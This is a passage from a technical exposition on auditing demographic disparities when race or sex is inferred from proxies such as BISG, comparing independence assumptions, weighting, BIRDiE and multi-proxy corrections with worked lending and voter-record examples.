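Xin and colleagues describe the residual part inconsistently. They first call it "residual noise" and "sampling variation", and later attribute it to structured proxy errors that correlate with prices. The later description is right, because chance would produce a far smaller difference than $1.71 in a file this large. The confusion seems to start in their derivation, which assumes that deviations from the average premium cancel out within each race. Concluding that only mixing remains also requires the independence assumption, which is that the deviations cancel out within each combination of race and label.

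Adding controls for local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the Black–White gap to $1.74 using reported race and $2.27 using proxy labels. The proxy still overstated the gap by 31%, compared with 29% without controls. These three controls evidently do not capture everything about a ZIP code that affects both price and labelling. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the same controls brought the proxy estimates within six cents of those based on reported race.

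### When the two errors cancel

An uncorrected audit can be right even when the proxy makes many mistakes and independence fails. In the lending example, mixing shrinks the true gap of −20 points by 6.3 points. If approval rates within each true group are 12 points lower for people with label 1, the residual term offsets this reduction, and the uncorrected estimate is −20. Dividing by γ to correct for mixing would then give an incorrect estimate of −29.1.

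A much smaller violation is enough for the correction to make the estimate worse. With the lender's proxy, the uncorrected gap is closer to the truth than the corrected one once approval rates are about 5 points lower for label 1 within each group. When the residual term has the opposite sign to the true gap, however, mixing and the residual term both make the disparity look smaller, and the correction brings the estimate closer to the truth as long as the observed gap still has the right sign. In the last column of the earlier table, the correction brings the estimate only slightly closer, from 2.2 to 3.3 points.

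Awasthi and colleagues' two experiments testing the correction fit this pattern. In the football data, the audited model used only a player's age and overall rating. Names were only weakly related to either input once nationality was known, so the residual term was small. The proxy mislabelled a quarter of the players, and the true gap averaged 14 points. Shrinkage was therefore the main error, and the correction helped.

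In the census data, the proxy and the income model shared most of their features. The proxy is more likely to label a woman "male" if her occupation and marital status resemble those of most men in the data, and the income model probably gives her a higher score for the same reasons. The residual term then has the same sign as the true gap, which would explain why the correction made the estimate worse.

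The seven census classifiers show how unreliable such cancellation is. One gave an estimated gap of 20.5 points when the true gap was 11.5. It was less than half a percentage point more accurate than a neural network that gave an estimate of 10.3. Mixing alone cannot overstate a gap, so at least 9 of the 20.5 points came from the residual term.

The choice of features also changed the estimate. Two logistic regressions that differed only in whether they used education had the same accuracy, 83.43%, but the estimated disparity was 13.5 points with education and 14.5 without it. The closest estimate, 12.0 points, came from a simpler model that used only marital status, occupation and family relationship. Independence may still have failed for that model. If its γ was 0.7, for example, mixing removed 3.4 points and the residual term added 4, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Without the true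 groups, an auditor cannot tell whether an estimate is close because the proxy is good or because the errors happened to cancel.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore looked for a method that does not assume conditional independence. They derived an exact formula for the true gap that also uses the proxy's error rates among people with a positive prediction. To estimate those rates, they obtained the true sex of a small number of people, choosing those with a positive outcome whose sex the proxy was least sure of. This took far fewer true labels than choosing people at random.

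### Overstatement and understatement in lending

Studies of real loan data have found errors in both directions. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014) tested BISG on about 292,000 mortgage applications with self-reported race and concluded that proxies probably overstate disparities. The American Financial Services Association, a trade association for lenders, commissioned the work while regulators were using BISG against auto lenders, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

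The errors they found point towards overstating the disparity. With an 80% cut-off, BISG identified only 24% of the Black applicants. It missed 98% of those who lived in tracts less than 10% Black, and it was more likely to miss Black and Hispanic applicants with higher credit scores and incomes. The Black applicants it did identify were therefore worse off financially than Black applicants in general, and a lender that relies on credit scores would reject them more often or charge them more.

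Mixing had the opposite effect. Of the applicants BISG labelled Black, 22% were not Black at the 80% cut-off and 44% were not at the 50% cut-off. We cannot tell from the error rates alone which effect was larger. Zhang's analysis of mortgage data provides more direct evidence because it compared disparities estimated using BISG with those estimated using self-reported race. According to Xin and colleagues, the BISG estimates tended to be too large.

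Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found the opposite in small-business lending. They studied applications made between 2017 and 2019 through Lendio, an online loan marketplace. Lendio's data do not include race, so they matched about 12,000 applicants to LinkedIn photographs and used an image classifier, followed by manual checks, to identify which applicants people would probably perceive as Black. The approval rate for Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points lower than for others when race was identified from photographs, but only 1.3 points lower when it was predicted by BISG, so the proxy missed 43% of the gap.

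Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders respond to how regulators measure race. A lender that wants to look compliant gains more by approving people with high BISG probabilities of being Black, including those who are not Black, than by approving Black applicants with low probabilities. The residual term would then have the opposite sign to the true gap, as in the last column of the earlier table. In support of this, they found that BISG understated disparities more for banks and other traditional lenders than for online lenders, which are more lightly regulated.

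Mixing could explain the understatement even if lenders do not cater to BISG. In a separate dataset of pandemic relief loans, Greenwald and colleagues report how often BISG agreed with the photographs. Their figures imply that about 38% of the borrowers BISG labelled Black were Black by the photographs, along with about 4% of the rest. The attenuation factor is the difference, about 0.34. If BISG performed similarly on the Lendio applicants, mixing alone would have reduced the gap from 2.3 points to 0.8. The observed gap of 1.3 is larger, so the residual term, if anything, had the same sign as the true gap. The sampling error is probably about 0.4 points, however, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.3 could be due to chance. Lenders may still cater to BISG, but the overall understatement is not evidence that they do.

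The way each study turned probabilities into labels may also matter. Chen and colleagues' mortgage analysis overstated disparities when it used cut-offs. Greenwald and colleagues instead assigned each label at random according to the BISG probability, so an applicant with a 30% probability of being Black had a 30% chance of that label. In a large sample, this gives the same approval rates as weighting each applicant by the probability, and weighting understated the Black and Hispanic disparities in Chen and colleagues' data. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) likewise treats the Lendio result as an example of bias from weighting. Random assignment adds many labelling errors unrelated to the lender's decisions, which lowers γ. A high cut-off removes many errors but selects people from the most segregated neighbourhoods. The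 auditor's choice of method could therefore make the same lender appear to discriminate more or less than it does.

More recent measurements do not all show bias in the same direction. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues analysed 1.46 million mortgage applications from Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware, New York and Virginia. They weighted applicants by the racial make-up of their census tract and compared the resulting approval rates with rates by reported race. The estimates were especially poor for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also cite an analysis in which cut-offs systematically understated disparities, contrary to the mortgage result of Chen and colleagues.

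Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues used BISG and two variants to estimate what share of each racial group belonged to each political party in about 200,000 North Carolina voter records. All three methods erred in the same direction, with the largest errors for minority groups. The variants share most of BISG's inputs, including census data on surnames and places, so similar estimates from several of these methods do not show that any of the estimates is right.

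## Other independence assumptions used for the same purpose

Dividing the observed gap by γ is one way to estimate a disparity from guessed groups. Other methods use different independence assumptions, which are easy to confuse with the original because they involve the same few variables. In the table, Z stands for the proxy's inputs, such as surname and address; S for the surname alone; G for the location; and X for any other recorded characteristics.

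| Assumption | Formula | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ŷ ⊥ Ã given A | Dividing the observed gap by γ |
| Prediction and true group | Ŷ ⊥ A given Z | The weighted estimator |
| Prediction and surname | Ŷ ⊥ S given A, G and X | BIRDiE |
| Several proxies | Ã₁, Ã₂ and Ã₃ independent given A | Inferring error rates from how often proxies agree |

### Weighting people by their probabilities

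The weighted estimator does without labels. If p(z) is the probability that someone with inputs z belongs to group 1, then the estimated approval rate for group 1 is

Σ p(zᵢ) × ŷᵢ ÷ Σ p(zᵢ),

where the sums run over all applicants. Group 0's rate uses 1 − p(zᵢ) instead. An applicant with a two-thirds probability of belonging to group 1 counts as two thirds of a person in group 1 and one third in group 0.

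Chen and colleagues proposed this estimator for demographic parity and worked out its bias. In a large sample, the error in the rate for group a is

−E[Cov(1(A=a), Ŷ | Z)] ÷ P(A=a),

where 1(A=a) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reproduce the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the direction of the error.) With two groups, the error in the gap is −E[Cov(A, Ŷ | Z)] ÷ (b₁b₀). The residual covariance in the previous section compares people of the same true group who have different labels. This covariance compares people with the same name and address who belong to different true groups.

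The error is zero if Ŷ ⊥ A | Z, that is, if the model approves members of both groups at the same rate when they share the same proxy inputs. If it approves group 0 more often at every combination of surname and address, the weighted estimator understates the gap, as McCartan and colleagues show. This happens because, among people with the same surname and address, those approved are more likely than those refused to belong to group 0, but the estimator gives them all the same group weights.

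In the previous section's example of two imaginary neighbourhoods, the assumption holds when the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, because neighbours get the same decision whatever their group. The weighted estimator then gives the true gap of 40 points, while using labels gave 100. When the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, the assumption fails. The weighted estimator then gives 18.4 points instead of the true 10, so it can also overstate a disparity.

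### When the assumption holds automatically

An auditor can sometimes guarantee this assumption by conditioning the proxy probabilities on everything the audited model uses. People with the same Z then all have the same prediction, so within each value of Z the prediction has zero covariance with any other variable, and the bias is zero. For example, the North Carolina insurance premiums depend only on ZIP code, age and sex, so weighting by correct race probabilities for each combination of the three would give the right disparity.

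The same reasoning applies to human decisions, such as those of a manager who may react to names on job applications. McCartan and colleagues point out that if the proxy uses everything the manager saw, the weighted estimator is unbiased even when the manager discriminates by name.

The probabilities are hard to get. BISG gives the probability of each race for a surname and an address, but a lending model also uses income, debts and payment history. The auditor would need the probability of each race given all of these together, and census tables do not contain it. Adding the model's inputs to a list of proxy variables helps only if the resulting probabilities are correct.

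To estimate the true positive rate gap by weighting, the auditor also needs race probabilities that are correct among applicants who would repay. If repayment differs by race among people with the same inputs, probabilities that are correct for applicants overall will be wrong for those who would repay.

### The same lender under two assumptions

In the lending example with 10,000 applicants, the original assumption holds and the true gap is 20 points. Suppose the auditor knows each person's label and the composition of the two proxy groups. Then each person with label 1 has a 77.4% probability of belonging to group 1, and each person with label 0 has an 8.7% probability.

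The model approves 1,380 people with label 1, who contribute 1,068 approvals to group 1. The 4,020 approved people with label 0 contribute another 350. Dividing the total of 1,418 by 3,000 gives group 1 an approval rate of 47.3% instead of the true 40%. The remaining 3,982 approvals give group 0 a rate of 56.9% instead of 60%. The weighted estimator gives a gap of 9.6 points instead of 20.

The bias formula gives the same answer. The covariance between true group and approval is −0.0350 among people with label 1 and −0.0159 among people with label 0, which averages to −0.0218. Dividing by b₁b₀, which is 0.21, and changing the sign gives an error of +10.4 points. Adding this to −20 gives −9.6.

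Weighting does worse here than the uncorrected labels, which gave a gap of 13.7 points. When the original assumption holds, the weighted gap equals the observed gap multiplied by 1 − e₁ − e₀, which is 0.7 for this proxy. Mixing has already shrunk the true gap once, and splitting each person between the groups shrinks it again.

### Why both assumptions cannot hold when there is a disparity

As before, let r(a, ã) be the approval rate among members of true group a with label ã, and suppose that all four combinations of group and label contain people. The original assumption means that the label makes no difference within a group:

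r(1,1) = r(1,0) and r(0,1) = r(0,0).

The weighted estimator's assumption, with the label as the proxy's input, means that the group makes no difference within a label:

r(1,1) = r(0,1) and r(1,0) = r(0,0).

If both assumptions hold, all four rates are equal, so the model approves both groups at the same rate. Therefore, whenever there is a true disparity, at least one of the assumptions is false.

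With two groups, the proof requires even less, only that label 1 contain members of both groups. Group 1's overall rate then equals r(1,1), which equals r(0,1), which equals group 0's overall rate. The same argument applies when the inputs are names and addresses, provided members of both groups share at least one combination. It fails only if the proxy separates the groups perfectly.

The auditor cannot tell from the data which assumption is right. The approval rates of 44.5% and 58.3% for the two labels are consistent with a true gap of 20 points under the original assumption and 9.6 points under the other. An auditor who reports the weighted estimate because it seems more cautious is assuming that race makes no difference among people with the same name and address, and whether it does is often what the auditor wants to find out.

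The choice must be based on knowledge of the model. Weighting suits a model whose inputs are all in the proxy, such as an insurance pricing model that uses only ZIP code. Dividing by γ suits labels whose errors are unrelated to the model's inputs, such as answers from randomised response. Both assumptions fail for a typical credit model, because its inputs include payment history, which is related to neighbourhood within each race and to race within each neighbourhood. Under some conditions, the two estimates then lie on either side of the true gap, as the next section explains.

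### Using surnames within a neighbourhood

McCartan and colleagues propose an assumption that allows both race and location to affect the outcome directly. It requires only that surname add nothing once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known:

Ŷ ⊥ S | A, G, X.

This is close to the original assumption, with surname in place of the label, but it applies separately within each location. When the proxy uses addresses, a lender's use of postcodes can violate the original assumption but does not by itself violate this one, because the comparison is between people who live in the same place.

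The difference from the weighted estimator's assumption is clearest for party registration. Weighting requires that, among people named Smith in one area, Black and White voters be equally likely to register as Democrats. That is much harder to believe than the surname assumption, which the earlier example illustrated by comparing White voters named Smith with White voters named Thomas.

In lending, the surname assumption holds if the model uses only postcode and income, and surname is unrelated to income among people of the same race and postcode. It fails if national origin connects surname with income, as in the earlier example of Asian applicants, or if the decision-maker reacts to names. An auditor who suspects name-based discrimination is therefore better off with weighting, provided the proxy includes everything the decision-maker saw.

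Both assumptions can hold together even when there is an overall disparity, because this one conditions on location. The earlier proof rules out only a gap within a single location. If an insurer prices by ZIP code alone, premiums don't vary by race or surname within a ZIP code, but average premiums can still differ by race because the groups live in different places.

### How many surnames identify a few rates

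Within one location, the mixing identity gives an equation for each surname:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = Σ P(A=a | S=s) × P(Ŷ=1 | A=a).

The auditor observes the left side, BISG supplies the first factor on the right, and the second factor is unknown. Each surname gives one equation and each race adds one unknown, so a large number of surnames helps the auditor solve for the unknowns.

In an invented example, a neighbourhood has two groups and three surnames. Group 1 makes up 20%, 50% and 90% of the people with each name, and the model approves 56%, 50% and 42% of them. Solving any two of the three equations gives approval rates of 40% for group 1 and 60% for group 0, and these rates also satisfy the third. If the surnames are equally common, the weighted estimator gives a gap of 6.6 points rather than 20.

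More generally, McCartan and colleagues arrange the probabilities in a matrix with one row for each surname and one column for each race, and require its rank to equal the number of races. This means that no column may be a linear combination of the others. With two groups, the condition holds if at least two surnames have different racial compositions. For example, if Black and White residents of an area had the same surnames in the same proportions, the data could not separate their approval rates. The equations must also be consistent, so adding the observed approval rates as another column must not raise the rank.

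Economists would call surname an instrumental variable here because it is related to race and, once location and other characteristics are held fixed, is related to the outcome only through race.

### From equations to estimates

The simplest way to solve the equations is to regress the decision on the race probabilities within each location. The auditor then averages the results for each race, weighting each location by the share of that race living there. This estimator is unbiased if the surname assumption holds, the BISG probabilities are correct and the rank condition is met. But with few people in each location, it can produce approval rates below zero or above 100%.

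McCartan and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. It starts from the BISG probabilities and a first guess at the approval rates, then alternates between two steps:

1. Update each person's race probabilities using the decision that person received.
2. Recalculate the approval rates by race, using the updated probabilities as weights.

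Suppose the current estimates of the approval rate are 40% for group 1 and 60% for group 0, and an applicant has a 50% probability of belonging to each group. If the model approved the applicant, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of group 1 to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 40%. If the model refused the applicant, the probability rises to 60%. The steps repeat until the estimates settle. Weighting by the final probabilities gives exactly the BIRDiE estimate, because these probabilities take the decision into account, which removes the covariance that biases ordinary weighting.

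The analyst must decide how much the rates can vary by location. One version assumes the same rates everywhere, another estimates them separately for each location, and a third pulls the estimates for small locations towards the overall average. The first version needs the least data but can give inaccurate estimates if the relationship between race and the outcome differs between locations.

To estimate true and false positive rates, the auditor can treat the decision and repayment together as one outcome with four possible values. BIRDiE then estimates how often each value occurs within each racial group, and the auditor computes the error rates from those frequencies. This requires the surname assumption to hold for the decision and repayment jointly.

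BIRDiE also relies on BISG's assumption about surname and location, and it requires census tables that describe the population under study. Loan applicants, for example, are not a random sample of residents, so McCartan and colleagues advise using the study population's racial make-up when it is known.

### The North Carolina test

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a random sample of one million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The outcome was party registration. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered as Democrats. The table shows the estimates from each method, all using BISG probabilities based on census blocks:

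| Method | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighted estimator | 24.1 |
| Most likely race as label | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates by location | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, partly pooled rates | 48.5 |

The standard weighted estimator underestimated the gap by more than half. BIRDiE removed 80% of that error but still underestimated the gap by 6.1 points. Over all parties and racial groups, BIRDiE's total error was about a quarter of the weighted estimator's and a third of the thresholded estimator's. The slower version took 23 seconds on a laptop.

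Using census blocks instead of counties to locate people raised the accuracy of the most likely race from 76.2% to 79.6%, but made little difference to the disparity estimates, which depended far more on the choice of assumption than on the quality of the proxy.

This outcome is especially unfavourable to weighting, however, because race is strongly related to party even among people with the same surname in the same neighbourhood. A model that uses mostly location and a few other recorded inputs could come much closer to satisfying the weighted estimator's assumption. The result is good evidence that BIRDiE works for voting, but an auditor of a credit model would still have to argue that surname is unrelated to creditworthiness among people of the same race in the same place.

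The same research team applied BIRDiE to US tax records, which do not record race. They estimated that Black and Hispanic filers were much less likely than White and Asian filers to claim the mortgage interest deduction, and that differences in home ownership could not fully explain the gap. They had no self-reported race data to check these estimates against.

### Name lists in place of census tables

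BIRDiE needs probabilities that link names to groups, which limits it mostly to the United States. Chasalow and colleagues make it usable elsewhere by replacing the surname tables with generated name lists. They use a model to turn names into numerical vectors and cluster names that resemble those on the lists. They then compare each cluster's geographic distribution with each group's. If a cluster of names is common only in areas with many Hispanic residents, people with those names are probably Hispanic.

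This method requires only that surname clusters, rather than individual surnames, be independent of location within each race. For example, Hispanic residents may have mostly Mexican surnames in one county and mostly Cuban surnames in another, as long as both kinds fall in the same cluster. The method still relies on BIRDiE's assumption about surname and outcome.

Chasalow and colleagues used these probabilities in BIRDiE to estimate the Democratic share of each racial group by county, with samples of one million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. For White voters, the typical county error was within 0.1 points of the error with standard BISG. For Black voters, it was 0.4 points larger in Florida but 1.0 points smaller in North Carolina. For Asian voters, it was 0.7 points larger in Florida and 1.6 points larger in North Carolina.

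The Asian results were affected by a weak surname list. Only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on the generated Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list made from census data. One reason is that the generated list includes "Lee", and most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. Adding first names reduced the county error in most cases.

Finer lists could also make the surname assumption easier to defend by separating national origins that the census combines. Chasalow and colleagues tried this on the 1900 census, which recorded Chinese and Japanese residents separately. Even there, only 19% of people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese.

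### Learning error rates from three proxies

An auditor with no true group labels at all may still be able to learn the proxy's error rates by comparing several proxies. The method of Zhu and colleagues requires three proxies that have the same error rates and make their errors independently of one another within each true group:

P(Ã₁=i, Ã₂=j, Ã₃=k | A=a) = P(Ã₁=i | A=a) × P(Ã₂=j | A=a) × P(Ã₃=k | A=a).

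Suppose the lender has three such proxies, each of which correctly labels 80% of group 1 and 90% of group 0. Of the 10,000 applicants, any one proxy gives label 1 to 3,100. Any two agree on label 1 for 1,990, and all three agree on it for 1,543. Let b be group 1's share of applicants, u the chance that a proxy gives label 1 to a member of group 1, and v the chance that it gives label 1 to a member of group 0. The counts then supply three equations:

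bu + (1 − b)v = 0.310

bu² + (1 − b)v² = 0.199

bu³ + (1 − b)v³ = 0.1543

The solution is b = 0.3, u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, which are the true values. Swapping the groups gives a second solution, which the auditor rules out by assuming that the proxies are more accurate than chance. With only two proxies, the auditor would have just the first two equations, too few to solve for three unknowns.

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. In the extreme case where the three proxies are copies of one another, they agree on all 3,100 people and the equations give u = 1 and v = 0. These values would mean that the proxies never make mistakes, so the method leaves the observed gap of 13.7 points uncorrected. Proxies that share only some of their errors also tend to look more accurate than they are, which makes the correction too small.

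Independence is plausible if one proxy is the randomised answer to a survey, another is based on names and a third on photographs, though their error rates would also have to be similar. It is implausible if three classifiers all use the same surname.

### Does this method avoid the original assumption?

Zhu and colleagues list conditional independence of the proxy label and the prediction among the assumptions their method drops. One variant of the method estimates a separate confusion matrix for each prediction, so the proxy may make more errors among approved people than among refused ones. The other estimates a single matrix for all predictions. This brings the assumption back, because conditional independence means that the proxy's error rates are the same for every prediction.

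The single-matrix variant did better on the COMPAS data, with defendants divided into Black and others. The three name-based proxies were right 69% of the time on average. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points for four of the seven models tested:

| Audited model | True gap | Proxy labels | Weighted | Single matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 24.2 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 14.6 |
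| Random forest | 23.9 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 19.2 | 13.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.0 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| COMPAS score | 25.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 22.0 |

Across the seven models, the error was 11% to 31% of the true gap with a single matrix and 15% to 45% with separate matrices. Uncorrected labels underestimated the gap by 41% to 51%. For two of the models, separate matrices did slightly worse than no correction. The single matrix also had smaller errors on true positive rates for every model. The method was meant to drop the assumption that the single matrix relies on, but it gave its best results on real proxies with that matrix.

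All the corrected estimates for demographic parity were still too small. Mistakes shared by the three name-based proxies would explain this, though a violation of the original assumption could also contribute. The weighted estimator did worst for every model, which is consistent with the double shrinkage in the lending example.

The variant with separate matrices avoids the original assumption, but it needs the proxies to be independent of one another among people with the same true group and the same prediction. Zhu and colleagues state a different requirement, that the proxies be independent given the true group alone. When the proxies have identical error rates, both requirements can hold only if the original assumption also holds.

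To see why, suppose that each of two proxies correctly labels 70% of approved members of group 1 and about 89% of refused members, for an average of 80% across the group, as in an earlier example. If the proxies err independently among approved members and among refused members, both are correct for 64.9% of the group. Independence within the group as a whole would require 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The two percentages are equal only when the proxies are equally accurate for approved and refused members.

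One cause can break several of these conditions at once. If neighbourhood wealth affects both the prediction and the errors of each address-based proxy, the proxies' errors will also be related to one another. Choosing proxies with unrelated sources of error is therefore more useful than adding a fourth or fifth proxy of the same kind.

Separate matrices often did better in the experiment on smiling faces described earlier. With one set of image features, they gave a smaller demographic parity error at three of four noise levels. But Zhu and colleagues had only one real proxy and added random noise to its labels. They created the other two by borrowing labels from similar photographs, which they assumed showed people of the same sex. This setup favours independence in a way that ready-made proxies for race do not.

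They recommend separate matrices when the proxies are independent and a single matrix otherwise, and suggest a chi-squared test as a rough check of independence. The test can mislead when applied to the labels alone. Two good proxies usually agree because both are related to the true group, so the test would find a relationship even if their errors were independent.

### Proxies that use the decision itself

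If a model refuses Black applicants more often than White ones, a refusal is a clue to an applicant's race. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add this clue to the proxy and call this "using context". They need a supplementary file that records both race and the decision, and they offer two ways to use it.

Their first method, cBISG, replaces an area's racial make-up with the racial make-up of the people there who received a given decision. It combines counts from the supplementary file with census counts, and uses the census alone for areas with no one in the file. It then multiplies by the surname probabilities, as BISG does. This requires S ⊥ (Ŷ, G) | A, which, leaving aside the other characteristics, is equivalent to BIRDiE's assumption together with BISG's assumption that surname and location are independent given race.

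The second method, MICSG, trains a model to predict race from the original proxy probabilities, the decision and other information such as income. It can start from any proxy and does not assume that surnames are independent of decisions.

An auditor can convert either proxy's output into approval rates with Bayes' rule. In the lending example, group 1 makes up 1,200 of the 5,400 approved applicants and 1,800 of the 4,600 refused ones, or 22.2% and 39.1%. Knowing these two shares is enough to recover its approval rate of 1,200 ÷ 3,000, or 40%. The proxy may be wrong about individuals, provided its average probability is right among the approved and among the refused. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call this mean consistency and prove that it makes the estimate unbiased. (Their printed formula averages the probabilities over all applicants. To give these shares, each average should cover only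 the people who received the decision in question.)

The ordinary probabilities in the lending example fail this condition. They are correct for each label overall, but average 26.3% among approved applicants, where the true share is 22.2%. That excess produces the weighted estimator's 9.6 points.

On the mortgage applications described in the previous section, MICSG estimated approval rates more accurately than weighting by census tract for all four groups studied. On the North Carolina voter records, cBISG's estimates of party membership were close to the true values for every racial group, unlike those of BISG and its two variants.

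The new methods had a large advantage in these comparisons. The mortgage proxy was trained on 70% of the applications, about a million people with recorded race and known decisions, and the voter proxy was trained on half of its sample. An auditor with so much labelled data from the same population could calculate the disparity directly and would hardly need a proxy.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that a small amount of labelled data could help, and suggest that lenders ask customers about race after making their decisions. The answers would have to include refused applicants, who have less reason to reply. If the racial makeup of those who reply differs from that of those who do not, the estimated shares will be wrong even with a flexible model.

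## Testing the assumption and bounding the disparity without it

An auditor who has only predictions and proxy labels can sometimes disprove the independence assumption but can never prove it. Stronger tests require knowing the true group of some people. An auditor who lacks this data, or who distrusts the assumption anyway, can report a range for the disparity instead of a single number.

### What the proxy labels alone can reveal

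With two groups and two labels, the matrix correction has two equations and two unknowns, so it nearly always has a solution. The data contradict the assumption only if that solution includes an approval rate below zero or above 100%. In the example of two imaginary neighbourhoods, where a true gap of 40 points appears as 100, the correction gives approval rates of 175% and −75%, a gap of 250 points, so the assumption must be false.

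Most violations are less obvious. The lender with 10,000 applicants approves 54% of them, and its corrected rates stay between 0 and 100% whenever the observed gap is between −53 and +45 points. In an earlier example, a violation changed the observed gap from −13.7 to −25.2 points. The corrected rates became 28% and 65%, which look plausible, but the true rates are 40% and 60%.

A proxy with many values allows a stronger test because it gives more equations than unknowns. Suppose the auditor has a probability p of belonging to group 1 for each applicant. If predictions are independent of p within each true group, and the probabilities are correct, the approval rate among people with probability p is

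r(0) + [r(1) − r(0)] × p.

The approval rates must therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against p. (BIRDiE's rank condition imposes a similar consistency requirement on surnames within a neighbourhood.) The table shows three invented lenders, each with equal numbers of applicants at three probabilities:

| Probability of group 1 | Independence holds | Violation bends the line | Violation leaves it straight |
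|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 58% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 42% | 42% | 34% |

The second lender fails the test, perhaps because its applicants from mixed neighbourhoods are unusually well paid. The third passes, although independence also fails there. Within each true group, its approval rate falls linearly by 20 points as p rises from 0 to 1. At any given p, its approval rate is also 20 points lower for group 1 than for group 0. Together, these effects produce a straight line with a slope of −40 points, while the true gap is −28.5 points.

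A bent line is not conclusive either, because incorrect probabilities can also bend it. Impossible rates and bent lines can count against the assumption, but only data that record the group and the outcome together can provide direct evidence for it. Bharti and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that the assumption cannot be tested without such data.

### A test on people whose group is known

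Suppose the lender surveys a random 500 of its applicants and all of them report their group. The auditor can then compare approval rates between the two labels within each true group. Under independence the rates should match, apart from sampling error. With the lender's usual proxy, the 500 people divide roughly as follows:

| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True group 1 | 120 | 30 |
| True group 0 | 35 | 315 |

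Because only 30 members of group 1 have label 0, the test can reliably detect only large differences. If the model approves 40% of group 1, the difference in approval rates between the two labels has a standard error of 10 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference would have to be about 28 points. Error rates are even harder to test because each uses only some of these people. If 60% of group 1 would repay, about 18 of the 30 count toward the true positive rate and 12 toward the false positive rate.

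Combining the two groups helps. The auditor can weight each group's difference as in the residual term, the part of the observed gap that comes from a failure of independence. The weighted sum has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The next table assumes that the approval rate differs between labels by the same amount in both groups:

| Difference between labels | Chance of detecting it | Error in the corrected gap |
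|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 3.8 points |
| 12 points | 45% | 9.1 points |
| 20 points | 86% | 15.1 points |

At a difference of about 5 points, the matrix correction can start to add more error than it removes, and this test would usually miss a difference of that size. A non-significant result from 500 people is therefore weak support for the assumption. The auditor would need about 6,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With that many, the auditor could calculate the gap directly from people's true groups, with a standard error of only 1.3 points, and would no longer need the assumption.

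### A measure of the violation

In their paper on equalised-odds post-processing, Awasthi and colleagues summarise violations of the error-rate version in one number. For each combination of outcome, prediction, true group and label, they calculate

|P(Ŷ=k, Ã=ã | Y=y, A=a) − P(Ŷ=k | Y=y, A=a) × P(Ã=ã | Y=y, A=a)|

and take the largest value. Leaving out Y gives a measure for the demographic parity version. In the population as a whole, the measure is zero exactly when the assumption holds.

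For yes-or-no predictions and two labels, this measure cannot exceed 0.25, so values that look small can be serious. In an earlier example, the proxy mislabelled 30% of approved members of group 1 and 10% of refused members. Half the group was approved, 20% was mislabelled, and 15% was both. If approval and mislabelling were independent, only 50% × 20%, or 10%, would be both, so the measure is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. With that value, 75% of mislabelled members were approved, compared with about 44% of the rest.

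In the data on drug use, the measure averaged between 0.032 and 0.036 for the three drugs in the paper's main results, and Awasthi and colleagues consider these values rather small. Their proxy had a 40% error rate, so a value of 0.033 corresponds to a difference of about 14 percentage points in the rate of positive predictions between correctly and incorrectly labelled people. But the test data contained only about 630 people, divided among four combinations of outcome and sex. Under exact independence, sampling error would typically give a value of 0.02 to 0.03, and averaging over 200 random splits does not remove this upward bias. The results are therefore compatible with both independence and a moderate violation.

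They also calculated the measure after deliberately corrupting the recorded group in the COMPAS and census data. The measure stayed small when they flipped group labels at random or for everyone whose score was close to the cut-off. When they flipped labels only for people whose outcomes the model mispredicted, the assumption clearly failed. In the census data, post-processing then greatly increased the model's bias, even at moderate noise levels.

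An auditor can use the measure to bound the bias. With two labels, the measure is the largest absolute covariance within any true group. The residual covariance is an average of the within-group covariances, so its absolute value can't exceed the measure. For the lender's approval rates, if the measure is 0.03, the observed gap can be off by up to 14 percentage points and the corrected gap by up to 20.

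### Why not use the labelled people directly?

An auditor who knows the true groups of 500 applicants can estimate the gap from them and ignore the proxy. This works without the independence assumption if the 500 are a random sample, but the estimate is imprecise because it leaves out the other 9,500 applicants.

The auditor can use the proxy labels of all 10,000 applicants without assuming independence. They first divide the applicants into four sets by label and decision. They then use the 500 people with known groups to estimate group 1's share of each set, and multiply that share by the size of the set to get the number of members. For example, group 1 makes up about 70% of the 1,380 approved applicants with label 1, or 960 people. Adding the group 1 members among the approved applicants with label 0 gives 1,200 approved members of group 1. The same calculation for the two refused sets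 gives 1,800 refused members. Because the auditor estimates the shares separately for each decision, this method allows the proxy's errors to depend on the decision.

| Estimate of the −20-point gap | Standard error | Assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the 500 | 4.8 points | No |
| Shares by label and decision | 3.5 points | No |
| Observed gap ÷ γ, with γ estimated from the 500 | 1.9 points | Yes |

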